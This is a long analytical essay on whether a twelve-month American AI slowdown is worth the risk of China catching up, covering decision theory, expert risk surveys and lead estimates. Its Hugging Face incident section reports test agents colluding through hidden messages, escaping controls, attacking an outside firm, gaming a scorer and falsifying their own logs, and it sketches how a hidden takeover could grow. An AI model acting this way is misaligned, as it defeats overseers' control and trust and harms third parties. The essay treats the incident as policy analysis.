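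The case for ranking permanent totalitarianism as worse than extinction starts from the fact that the dead don't suffer. If life under the regime were so bad that most people would be better off never having existed, every further generation would add to the harm. A regime that settled other planets could rule over many more people than have ever lived. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* presents lasting totalitarian rule as one of the world's pressing problems. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord counts an inescapable dystopia enforced by rulers as an existential catastrophe.

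Extinction and dictatorship can be ranked by their expected losses. Let *V* be the value of a good long-term future, so that extinction loses *V*. Let *r* be the chance that a dictatorship is permanent, and let *k* be the value of life under it as a fraction of the good future. Then *k* is 1 if the dictatorship's future is as good as the free one, 0 if it is no better than extinction, and negative if it is worse than extinction. Ignoring the harm done by a dictatorship that eventually ends, the expected loss from a dictatorship is *r*(1 − *k*)*V*.

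With *r* at 0.2 and *k* at 0.3, the loss is 0.14*V*, and extinction is about seven times as bad. With *r* at 0.9 and *k* at −0.5, the loss is 1.35*V*, and the dictatorship is worse than extinction. Since *r* can't exceed 1, the dictatorship can be worse than extinction only if *k* is negative. At *r* = 0.5, *k* would have to be below −1, which means a future further below zero in value than the good future is above it.

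So the second ranking is coherent, but it applies only to a regime that is very likely to be permanent and cruel enough to make most lives not worth living. Someone who applies it to China has to argue that the regime would be both. It is easier to argue that a Chinese victory carries a small risk of such a regime, and that risk should be included in the estimate of how bad a Chinese victory would be on average. Unless the risk is large, extinction is still worse than a Chinese victory.

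### What a Chinese lead would bring

Anthropic wrote two scenarios for 2028 to show what is at stake. In the good one, the United States has tightened its export controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set the rules for AI.

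In the bad scenario, the United States has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services around the world, especially in poorer countries, which gives the Chinese leadership influence there.

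That would be bad for the United States, but China would not be ahead, let alone dominant. The post's introduction mentions China overtaking America and authoritarian governments setting the rules, but its scenario stops at near-parity. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. An assessor who wants to include a permanent Chinese dictatorship in the table therefore needs another source for it.

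The post is more alarming about repression. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to control ethnic minorities. Better AI would make such control cheaper and more thorough. China has also exported surveillance technology that helped other autocrats suppress dissent.

One objection is that repression at home does not show a will to dominate abroad. The repression in Xinjiang is evidence of how the Chinese Communist Party treats people already in its power, and many governments have brutalized their own citizens without trying to rule other countries. Anthropic also mentions conduct beyond China's borders, such as hacking foreign governments, selling surveillance equipment and building an army that can surpass America's. But states do these things for profit, security and influence as well as for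 conquest, and democracies do some of them too.

The objection has limits, because a state's aims may grow with its power. China's leaders cannot now impose their will on the whole world, so their present conduct is only weak evidence of what they would do if they could. They might also dominate other countries for defensive reasons. A government with a decisive strategic advantage would be tempted to stop every other country from ever building a competing AGI, which alone would require a good deal of control over them. Barak writes that a world with China as the dominant power would not be free if China's present regime does not change. He doesn't say how unfree it would be, and it could be anything from Chinese vetoes over foreign policy to Chinese-style policing everywhere. Given the objection, the harsher end of that range is less likely but still possible.

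### How much racing can gain

At best, racing replaces a Chinese-led future with an American-led one, so its gain on this row is the difference in value between those two futures, not between a Chinese-led future and a perfect one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that badness runs from 0 for a free, safe future to 100 for extinction, and that outcomes worse than extinction score above 100. A Chinese-led future might have a 70 percent chance of mainly meaning Chinese influence (badness 10), a 25 percent chance of harsh but temporary domination (40), and a 5 percent chance of permanent totalitarianism (160). Its average badness is then 7 + 10 + 8 = 25. Suppose an American-led future averages 10, because it has dangers of its own. Each percentage point of probability moved from Chinese to American leadership then reduces expected badness by 0.15, rather than the 0.25 it would if an American-led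 future had no dangers.

Counting how bad the American-led future is can change the verdict. In the second invented case from the worked example, the slowdown cut the chance of losing control by half a percentage point and raised the chance of rival domination by two points. If loss of control scores 100 and domination 25, the two effects cancel at 50 each. But this scores every future without a listed disaster at 0. If the alternative to either disaster is the American-led future, with an average score of 10, the benefit of the slowdown is 0.5 × (100 − 10) = 45 and the harm is 2 × (25 − 10) = 30, so the slowdown is clearly the better choice. The American average of 10 already includes the danger of dictatorship at home, so an assessor who uses it should not count that danger again in a separate row.

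How bad an American-led future would be depends largely on who controls the AI. Barak worries about a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", AI officials who would never leak, resign or blow the whistle if a government told them to pursue its opponents. He notes that Congress and the courts have been slower than the executive to adapt to AI. The methods *AGI and Lock-in* describes would work as well for an American dictator as for a Chinese one.

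There is still a good reason to expect an American victory to turn out differently from a Chinese one. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution could resist all change except from a few chosen sources, such as democratic voting. A democracy with the lead is more likely to keep such a source of change, so that later generations can undo its mistakes, whereas a one-party state has strong reasons to remove it. But this advantage lasts only as long as the United States remains a democracy. Measuring the gain from racing as the full difference between Chinese rule and a free world therefore assumes that an American victory would guarantee a free world.

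## Testing whether a worst-case rule can choose

Premise 1 of the argument against caution bans every option that could end in catastrophe, so it permits neither racing nor a slowdown if both could. Decision theorists have better rules for choosing among options that may all end badly. Some need no probabilities, which appeals to people who think nobody can estimate the chance of runaway AI. Whether a cautious assessor can choose between racing and a slowdown depends on which rule they use and which outcomes they consider.

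### Three rules and one table

Suppose the only unknown is how hard it is to align AI with its developers' intentions. Restraint means the twelve-month slowdown by American developers alone, and racing means no slowdown. The scores are invented, with 0 for a good future and −100 for extinction.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | −100 (humans lose control) | 0 (things go well) |
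| Restraint | −20 (humans keep control, but the benefits come late) | −60 (a rival wins) |

The worst outcome is −100 for racing and −60 for restraint, so maximin, which picks the least bad worst outcome, favours restraint.

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* defines minimax regret as choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable score. If alignment is hard, the best score is −20, so racing has a regret of 80 and restraint has none. If alignment is easy, the best score is 0, so restraint has a regret of 60 and racing has none. This rule also picks restraint, because its largest regret is 60, compared with 80 for racing.

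A third rule is to minimise the probability of the worst outcome. Here the worst outcome is −100, and only racing can lead to it, so this rule also favours restraint if there is some chance that alignment is hard. A cautious person can therefore use this rule to choose between the two options, even though both have terrible worst cases.

If a rival's victory is as bad as extinction, the −60 becomes −100. Maximin then produces a tie, because both options have a worst outcome of −100. Minimax regret picks racing, because its largest regret is 80, compared with 100 for restraint. The third rule picks restraint only if alignment is more likely to be hard than easy.

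Maximin and minimax regret give different results when the rival's victory scores between −80 and −100. Above −80 both favor restraint, and below −100 both favor racing. Steel points out that some writers have based the precautionary principle on maximin and others on minimax regret, although a principle meant to guide policy can't rest on both. An assessor who appeals to "the worst case" should say which rule they are using.

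Maximin also gives full weight to very unlikely outcomes once they are listed. In the earlier invented example, a Chinese-led future had a 5 percent chance of permanent totalitarianism, with a badness of 160. If the table lists that outcome as −160, and only under restraint, then under maximin, racing is the better choice. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives an example from medicine. A new heart drug would probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. Under maximin, the regulator should reject the drug.

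He also argues that people can't avoid probabilities, because anyone who has to choose acts as if they had assigned one. In the first table, restraint has the smaller expected loss if the chance that alignment is hard exceeds three in seven, or about 43 percent. Someone who picks restraint by maximin acts as if they believed the chance was above that threshold, even if they refuse to name a figure.

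### When extinction is possible under both options

The table assumes that restraint is certain to prevent a loss of control, but a year's delay can't guarantee that. A third column could represent the possibility that alignment is so hard that the extra year isn't enough, with −100 for both options. The options would then tie under maximin even if a rival's victory scored only −60. They would still tie if restraint cut the chance of extinction from 50 percent to one in a million, because maximin depends only on whether the worst outcome can happen. Phillips-Robins finds the same problem in pandemic policy, where every available measure leaves some chance of disaster, so maximin gives no guidance.

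Adding the third column doesn't change the choice under minimax regret, because both options do equally badly there and neither has any regret. Other columns can change it. In one, American developers would keep control of AGI, but a rival that overtook them would not. Racing then scores 0 and restraint −100, so restraint has a regret of 100 and the rule picks racing. In another, a year of safety work would save everyone with no downside, so racing also has a regret of 100. With both columns in the table, the two options tie.

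Minimising the probability of the worst outcome breaks these ties. In the first invented case from the worked example, the slowdown cut the chance of losing control from 10 percent to 8 percent, so the rule favours the slowdown if loss of control is the worst outcome. Only the direction of the change matters, so people who disagree widely about the level of risk can still use the rule if they agree that a year of safety work would lower the risk. If the slowdown would instead raise the total risk by putting a careless developer in the lead, the rule favours racing.

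This rule is easy to confuse with maximin. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) recommends maximin for AI policy and defines it as choosing the approach with the best worst-case outcome. He concludes that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. But making a catastrophe less likely leaves the worst outcome as bad as before, so his conclusion depends on the third rule. He also doesn't consider whether regulation itself might cause a catastrophe. That matters little for the California bill he supports, which would have imposed basic safety requirements, but it would be a serious gap in an argument for a long slowdown.

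A serious weakness of the third rule is that it ignores every outcome except the worst. In the second invented case, the slowdown cuts the chance of losing control from 10 percent to 9.5 percent but raises the chance of rival domination from 4 percent to 6 percent, so the chance of one disaster or the other rises from 14 percent to 15.5 percent. The rule still picks the slowdown, even if domination is nearly as bad as extinction.

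Boyer-Kassem discusses a more careful version by the philosopher Martin Peterson. It favors the act less likely to be fatal only if the fatal outcomes are equally undesirable, the risks are not negligible and one act is sufficiently more likely to be fatal than the other. A difference of half a point might not be enough. This version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act, so it too would overlook the growing risk of domination.

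Peterson proposed this rule to prove that even such a weak rule contradicts other requirements of rational choice, not to recommend it. One of those requirements is that some cut in the risk of a fatal outcome can exactly offset a greater chance of a worse survivable outcome. Boyer-Kassem rejects this requirement because the idea behind precaution is that ordinary benefits can't make up for a catastrophe. His objection is less useful in the dispute over AI, where opponents of restraint warn of another catastrophe, not just lost benefits.

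A pessimist who has only rough probability ranges can also choose. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two grounds for focusing on the worst case, one of which its abstract calls ambiguity aversion. This means acting as if the probabilities are unfavourable when nobody can state them precisely. Suppose all disasters are equally bad, and the chance of one is between 5 and 30 percent with racing and between 10 and 20 percent with a slowdown. The pessimist compares the upper bounds, 30 and 20 percent, and picks the slowdown. Strict maximin would rank the two options equally, because it ignores probabilities and the worst outcome of each is equally bad.

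All these methods require a list of possible outcomes. Boyer-Kassem cites other writers who think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete, as it was when industry adopted chemicals later found to damage the ozone layer. An assessor can allow for unforeseen outcomes, but these could come from either racing or restraint.

### Manson's objection to mere possibility

Clarke's claim that strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves draws on an argument by the philosopher Neil Manson, which Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. Manson divides every version of the principle into a damage condition (what harm the activity might do), a knowledge condition (how much evidence connects the activity with the harm) and a remedy. He calls it the "catastrophe principle" when the damage is a catastrophe and the knowledge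 condition requires only that the harm be possible.

He objects to the catastrophe principle as critics object to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended Christian belief as a precaution, since unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. But God might also punish people who believe only to protect themselves. Any precaution could likewise lead to a catastrophe of its own, so the principle both requires and forbids it.

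The usual fix is to require better evidence. According to Hopster, all scholars who work on the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. This requirement rules out the vengeful god. But Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the side effects of the precaution meet the same standard of evidence. With AI, the dangers of racing and of restraint probably both meet a modest standard.

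Someone could raise the standard until only one chain passes. Turner and Hartzell warn that a very strict standard makes the principle useless where the science is uncertain, which is where people want to use it. Phillips-Robins adds that the right threshold varies with the danger. A 0.01 percent risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001 percent risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not. Regulators need estimates of probability and harm to set such thresholds, and he thinks they might as well use those estimates to weigh costs against benefits directly.

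Two other repairs work less well. The philosopher Per Sandin proposes judging a precaution only against the danger that is salient in its context. Giving a surgical patient antibiotics then counts as a precaution because it guards against infection, even if it also promotes resistant bacteria. Steel replies that nothing justifies ignoring a plausible and significant side effect. For AI, Sandin's proposal would let people in the caution frame ignore China and people in the competition frame ignore loss of control.

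The second repair relies on the common belief that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, building dangerous AI is worse than failing to stop China from building it. Steel answers that a government that imposes a regulation is also acting, so it can't treat the harm its regulation causes as an omission. His answer applies less to a company that slows down voluntarily, because the company is declining to build something.

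### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts maximin to cases in which it is more plausible. He called the result a "Rawlsian" principle, after John Rawls, in a paper that Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, describe as seminal. As Steel states Gardiner's rule, it recommends a precaution if four conditions hold:

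- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the possible outcomes.
- The precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Every alternative may lead to catastrophe.

Racing, as the alternative to a slowdown, meets the last condition. The first condition is doubtful. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. He calls the figure a best guess, but that is still some information. The twelve-month slowdown clearly fails the second condition, because it might only postpone a loss of control. It also fails the third if it carries a real risk of letting a rival win.

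A worldwide halt does better on the second condition while it lasts, but delaying medical advances would be a large sacrifice. Safety measures that require little sacrifice do better on the third condition, though few of them are certain to prevent a catastrophe. Steel doubts that the rule would help much even if all four conditions held, because many other decision rules would also recommend accepting protection against disaster that requires almost no sacrifice.

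Racing doesn't satisfy Gardiner's rule either if someone proposes it as a precaution against Chinese domination. It can't guarantee that China loses, and it may cause humanity to lose control over AI. The rule therefore gives neither side a reason to use maximin.

### Steel's test applied to a slowdown

Steel answers the charge of contradiction by requiring consistency, meaning that a version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution must not also advise against it. He applies this to pre-emptive war. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, precaution could not justify the invasion. A second requirement, efficiency, favors the less costly of the precautions that meet the first.

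Both options fail under the version of the rule that requires only a scientifically plausible mechanism for catastrophe. Racing, even as a precaution against China, fails because it risks loss of control, and the twelve-month slowdown fails because a delay longer than the American lead could end in Chinese domination.

A three-month slowdown might pass, because a five-month lead would survive it. But if the lead might be only two months, the three-month slowdown also fails. Steel's test can therefore separate proposals that look alike in principle, provided the assessor has a decent estimate of the lead.

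Steel also allows the conditions to vary with the context, which gives an assessor a worrying amount of freedom. If the harm condition is human extinction rather than any catastrophe, Chinese domination no longer meets it, and the twelve-month slowdown passes unless someone can show that it could plausibly lead to extinction. It might, since a rival could lose control of its own AGI. The assessor could also change the result through the standard of evidence. If the evidence for loss of control is stronger than the evidence for domination, a standard set between the two would advise against racing and permit the slowdown, and it would do the opposite if the evidence for domination is stronger.

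Steel does limit this freedom. He rules out versions of the precautionary principle that allow scientific uncertainty as a reason for inaction, and he wants the strength of a precaution to match the plausibility and severity of the threat. But these limits don't determine which harms count as catastrophes. In a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Manson complains that Steel leaves "catastrophe" undefined. Steel calls the possible effects of climate change catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. He does not think an effective carbon tax would be catastrophic, since he puts its cost at 1 to 3.5 percent of world output by 2050. Manson asks how anyone should compare a health catastrophe with an economic one.

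The comparison is even harder for AI, because one side fears extinction and the other fears the loss of political freedom. Steel's test can't rank the severity of these outcomes, so an assessor has to rank them before using it.

### Vredenburgh on types of risk and the scope of a decision

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, raises two further problems in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. The first concerns what kind of disaster people are trying to prevent. Vredenburgh uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is one of abrupt catastrophe, caused by someone with centralised control over the means to cause it, as in a nuclear war. An accumulative risk grows as connected systems gradually weaken until a shock brings them down.

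She compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could still borrow from others. Small failures therefore gave regulators no reason to tighten the rules until the whole system had become fragile. AI could weaken political, economic and military systems in the same way, with no single model responsible.

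The twelve-month slowdown would do little about this, because companies would keep selling their existing models, and businesses and governments would keep building them into their operations. Vredenburgh suggests monitoring the resilience of whole systems, much as central banks test whether commercial banks could survive a sudden shock. The slowdown looks better if the main danger is a decisive catastrophe caused by a new, much more capable model.

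The second problem Vredenburgh raises is that the precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to judge each model release alone or the whole series together, and the two give opposite answers. One slightly more advanced model adds very little to the chance of extinction and may bring large benefits, so the principle seems to permit it. The same may be true of every model after it. The threshold for "too much risk" is vague, so no single release obviously crosses it, yet the whole series could add up to a risk that the principle would forbid.

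The harms of restraint can also accumulate unnoticed. One month's delay helps China little, but twelve months may give it the lead. The comparison is biased if an advocate of restraint adds up the danger of every future model but judges the delay one month at a time, or if an opponent counts a year of lost progress but only one model's risk. A fair assessment of the running example compares a full year of racing with a full year of delay, including the later effects of each.

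### When precaution cannot pick a side

The claim that caution gives no answer is true of some rules and false of others.

| Rule | It cannot choose if | It can choose if |
|---|---|---|
| Ban any option that could end in catastrophe | Every option could | At least one option could not |
| Maximin | The worst possible outcomes are equally bad | One option's worst outcome is less bad |
| Minimax regret | The largest regrets are equal | One option's largest regret is smaller |
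| Minimise the probability of the worst outcome | It is equally likely either way, or nobody can tell which option makes it likelier | Someone can tell which option makes it likelier |
| Steel's consistency test | The version in use advises against every option | At least one option passes |

Premises 2 and 3 are enough to leave the ban unable to choose. For maximin to be unable to choose, the options' worst outcomes must also be equally bad. In practice they often are, because almost any slowdown leaves some chance of extinction. If nothing on the list is worse than extinction, strict maximin can't choose between the twelve-month slowdown and racing.

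The claim fails against the fourth rule if someone has good reason to think that one option makes the worst outcome more likely. An opponent of restraint can fairly reply that this rule relies on a judgement about probability and ignores the second-worst outcome. These objections are a good reason to estimate both dangers.

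## Estimating how far a slowdown lowers the risk of losing control

Nearly every published probability of AI catastrophe, like Hubinger's, is an estimate of the total risk. To compare the two choices, we need to estimate how much of that risk a year's slowdown would remove. A year that halves a 4 percent risk lowers it by two percentage points, while a year that leaves a 50 percent risk unchanged gains nothing. The total still matters because the reduction can't be larger than it.

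### What researchers say about the total risk

The best-known survey comes from the research group AI Impacts, which collected answers for its latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 people remained after screening. Their median estimate was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. About a quarter of them gave 25 percent or more.

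The question is broad. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 version, which asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It sets no deadline. It also doesn't mention misalignment, so a respondent could include a pandemic that terrorists started with AI's help. The 10 percent therefore covers more than extinction, and these respondents would probably give a lower figure for loss of control alone.

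The sample has problems too. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 round. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys may attract junior people and people keen to be heard. AI Impacts itself thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less.

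Some of those researchers give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two alongside Hubinger's "more than 10 percent". Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. We would also need Williams's estimate with a slowdown to calculate how far he thinks one would lower the risk.

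The meaning of a risk estimate also depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years without further safeguards. In that study, losses of over $100 billion counted as catastrophic, even if they came from a cyberattack that killed nobody. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper behind the figure, the experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks as one of their three main concerns, followed by the centralisation of power.

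Wording can't explain all of the disagreement. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts the same question, about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 percent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give a figure. Estimates also depend on who takes part. At a public event at Harvard on AI risk, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent before anyone spoke, and the organisers attributed the gap between this figure and AI researchers' estimates partly to self-selection.

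Some national security practitioners, who might be expected to focus on competition with rivals, share AI safety researchers' concern. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey of 111 American practitioners, in which 61 percent put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for pressing on to keep the American lead.

A working range of 5 to 20 percent for the total risk seems reasonable. It runs from the 2023 median to slightly above the latest mean. Some well-informed people give lower or higher estimates, and none of these figures is based on a measured frequency.

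### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software and had given them fewer safeguards than its products have. It intended to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI.

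Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. Others risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Some also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

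The incident is direct evidence of misalignment. The agents pursued goals that nobody at OpenAI intended, got round technical controls and cooperated on a large scale. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and acknowledged that training had reinforced some of the cheating. Anyone who thought such behaviour happened only in contrived experiments should now take the risk more seriously.

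The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they did little lasting damage. They also misunderstood the test, trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't make. OpenAI's technical report claims that its product guardrails would have detected the incident. That is reassuring about those products, but less so about future models in a company's own test environment, where this attack began. The attack on Hugging Face was under way by 11 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

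Writing in a personal capacity, METR investigator Cotra (2026) reaches a darker conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she writes, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be *able* to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she sketches how it could grow as the company hands more work to AI. But her judgment of how far the behaviour has come is not an estimate of how likely it is to go the rest of the way. One reader doubted that most routes to a takeover would exist within six months. Another suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to finish its task, and that it communicated and hid information because doing so was useful. This explanation is plausible but not very comforting, because an AI could do great harm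 in pursuit of a modest goal.

In September 2026 Anthropic rated misalignment risk as low, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown. These positions are compatible if the rating describes present models and the request concerns their successors. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The low rating is therefore weak evidence about the total risk over the next decade, and the July attack doesn't prove that this risk is high.

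### What people could do with a year

A slowdown lowers the risk only if people use the time to reduce it in ways they would not have done anyway. Amodei expects an extra year or two to help greatly but gives no figure.

Researchers could use a slowdown to find out why current models misbehave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks this requires outside researchers to rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. In a more demanding experiment, called an ablation test, researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This work takes computing power and staff that a company in a close race would rather use for its next model.

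Testing also improves with more time. METR's team planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited it back twice. The team found the falsified records only on its second-to-last day, so a two-day visit would probably have missed one of its most worrying findings.

Security is a less convincing reason for a year's delay. After the incident, OpenAI began to isolate its test machines better, restrict their internet access and monitor the agents' written reasoning more closely. It delayed some training runs to do this but didn't need the whole industry to stop. An assessor should credit the slowdown only with security work that companies would otherwise skip or finish too late.

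Institutions may need the time more. In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. A company can fix its internal reporting in weeks, but governments might need more than a year to write rules, hire inspectors and decide what a company must prove before it trains a stronger model.

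AI can speed up safety work as well. METR did not have time to read more than a thousand very long transcripts by hand, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The August 2026 result on automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do safety research, is further evidence that safety work can speed up as models improve. But METR said its agents were often unreliable, and a misaligned agent might hide the problem it was supposed to find.

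This affects when a slowdown would be most useful. Suppose a safety team completes one project a month with today's models and could complete three a month with next year's. A year at today's level would then yield 12 extra projects, compared with 36 at next year's level. But waiting is dangerous because next year's models may be the ones that escape. AI also speeds up the work of making AI more capable, which is one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. A cap on research computing would therefore do more good if it exempted safety research.

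### Belrose's objections

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She was opposing a moratorium that would have left researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

She objected that a pause deprives alignment researchers of evidence. Engineers get complex systems right by building them, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and a pause interrupts that process. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general system to study and so worked mostly on theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led that work, later admitted that its efforts had failed.

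Her objection was much stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense then, and compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models act on their own, deceive and cheat, so researchers have plenty to study. But part of the objection still holds, because some failures appear only in stronger models. Six months before the July attack, the typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent that edited its tests or looked at forbidden answers. Researchers who had spent a year studying those models might never have seen hundreds of agents conspire. This is a reason to prefer slow progress to a complete freeze.

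Belrose also thought that developers could already align models like GPT-4 fairly well, and that training would almost certainly make an AI less likely to plot in secret because it adjusts the model's internal workings directly. The July incident counts against this optimism. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during one training run, and that training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI wanted to remove. The incident doesn't refute Belrose, because those agents were not hiding a long-term plan.

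She also objected that a pause could lead to a sharper jump later. Chips would keep improving while development stood still, and when the pause ended, companies could use all the extra computing power at once. Researchers would have little chance to learn from models of intermediate strength. At the rate she cites, computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which makes it 16 times greater after a decade but only about 1.3 times greater (2^(1/2.5)) after one year. The jump could be bigger, because companies would also keep buying chips and finding better methods.

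Ending the slowdown gradually would reduce this danger, though Belrose doubted that governments would manage it. In the running example, every new level of capability arrives a year late. If companies rushed to catch up after the slowdown, the later levels would arrive almost on the original schedule, and most of the extra time for safety work would disappear. Belrose also warned that research would move to less careful countries. That risk depends on how quickly those countries can catch up.

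### A range for the twelve-month slowdown

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the reduction. Suppose that making very capable AI safe takes between 1 and 100 years of research at the present pace, with each doubling in that range equally likely. If dangerous systems are *T* years away, the chance that the work is still unfinished when they arrive is 1 − log *T* / log 100. A delay increases *T*, which lowers this chance. If a fixed share of the unfinished cases ends in catastrophe, the delay removes the same fraction of the risk whether the risk without it is 5 percent or 20 percent.

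The work is unfinished in about 85 percent of cases with two years left and about 76 percent with three, so the extra year removes about a tenth of the risk.

An American slowdown may not provide a full extra year, however. If the American lead is five months and Chinese developers keep to their own schedule, someone reaches the dangerous level only five months later than without the slowdown.

| Time left without a slowdown | Share of the risk removed by 12 extra months | Share removed by 5 extra months |
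|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 8% |
| 2 years | 10% | 5% |
| 5 years | 6% | 3% |

A defensible estimate is that the twelve-month slowdown lowers the risk of losing control by 0.1 to 3 percentage points. The low end assumes a total risk of 5 percent, five years left and only five extra months gained. The high end assumes a total risk of 20 percent, one year left and all twelve months gained. Gaining all twelve would require Chinese progress to slow as much as American progress, perhaps because Chinese developers rely on American models. With a total risk of 10 percent and two years left, the reduction is half a percentage point for five extra months and one point for twelve.

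Both ends of the range assume that developers keep up their safety work during the delay, that they don't rush afterwards, and that whoever reaches the dangerous level first can use the results. The reduction could exceed 3 points if AI made the extra year of safety research unusually productive. The risk could instead rise if a Chinese developer reached that level first and was much less careful than the American one would have been.

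## Estimating how far a slowdown lets China catch up

The simplest way to estimate the American lead after a slowdown is to subtract the slowdown's length from the current lead, as in the earlier example with a five-month lead. Amodei reasons this way in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI.

The subtraction is right only if China's speed doesn't depend on America's. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (2026) reports that some experts compare Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. On this view, slowing American developers would slow Chinese developers too. The subtraction also requires a known lead, but estimates range from about four to nine months.

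### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index. An American model has topped the index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch has also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind, or 8 points on the index. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so this gap is a guide to China's position, but only a rough one because some Chinese models are closed. The top score has risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months, not four. The two figures would be consistent if American models had just improved unusually fast.

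scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the laggard's current level from how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's current level. Published gaps are nearly always of the first kind, but how far a slowdown lets China catch up depends on the second, which nobody can observe in advance.

In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison on cyber tasks, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A joint American and British assessment later put Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, about six months behind in cyber skills, according to a Council on Foreign Relations discussion. Moonshot claims that K3 is comparable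 to the best American models.

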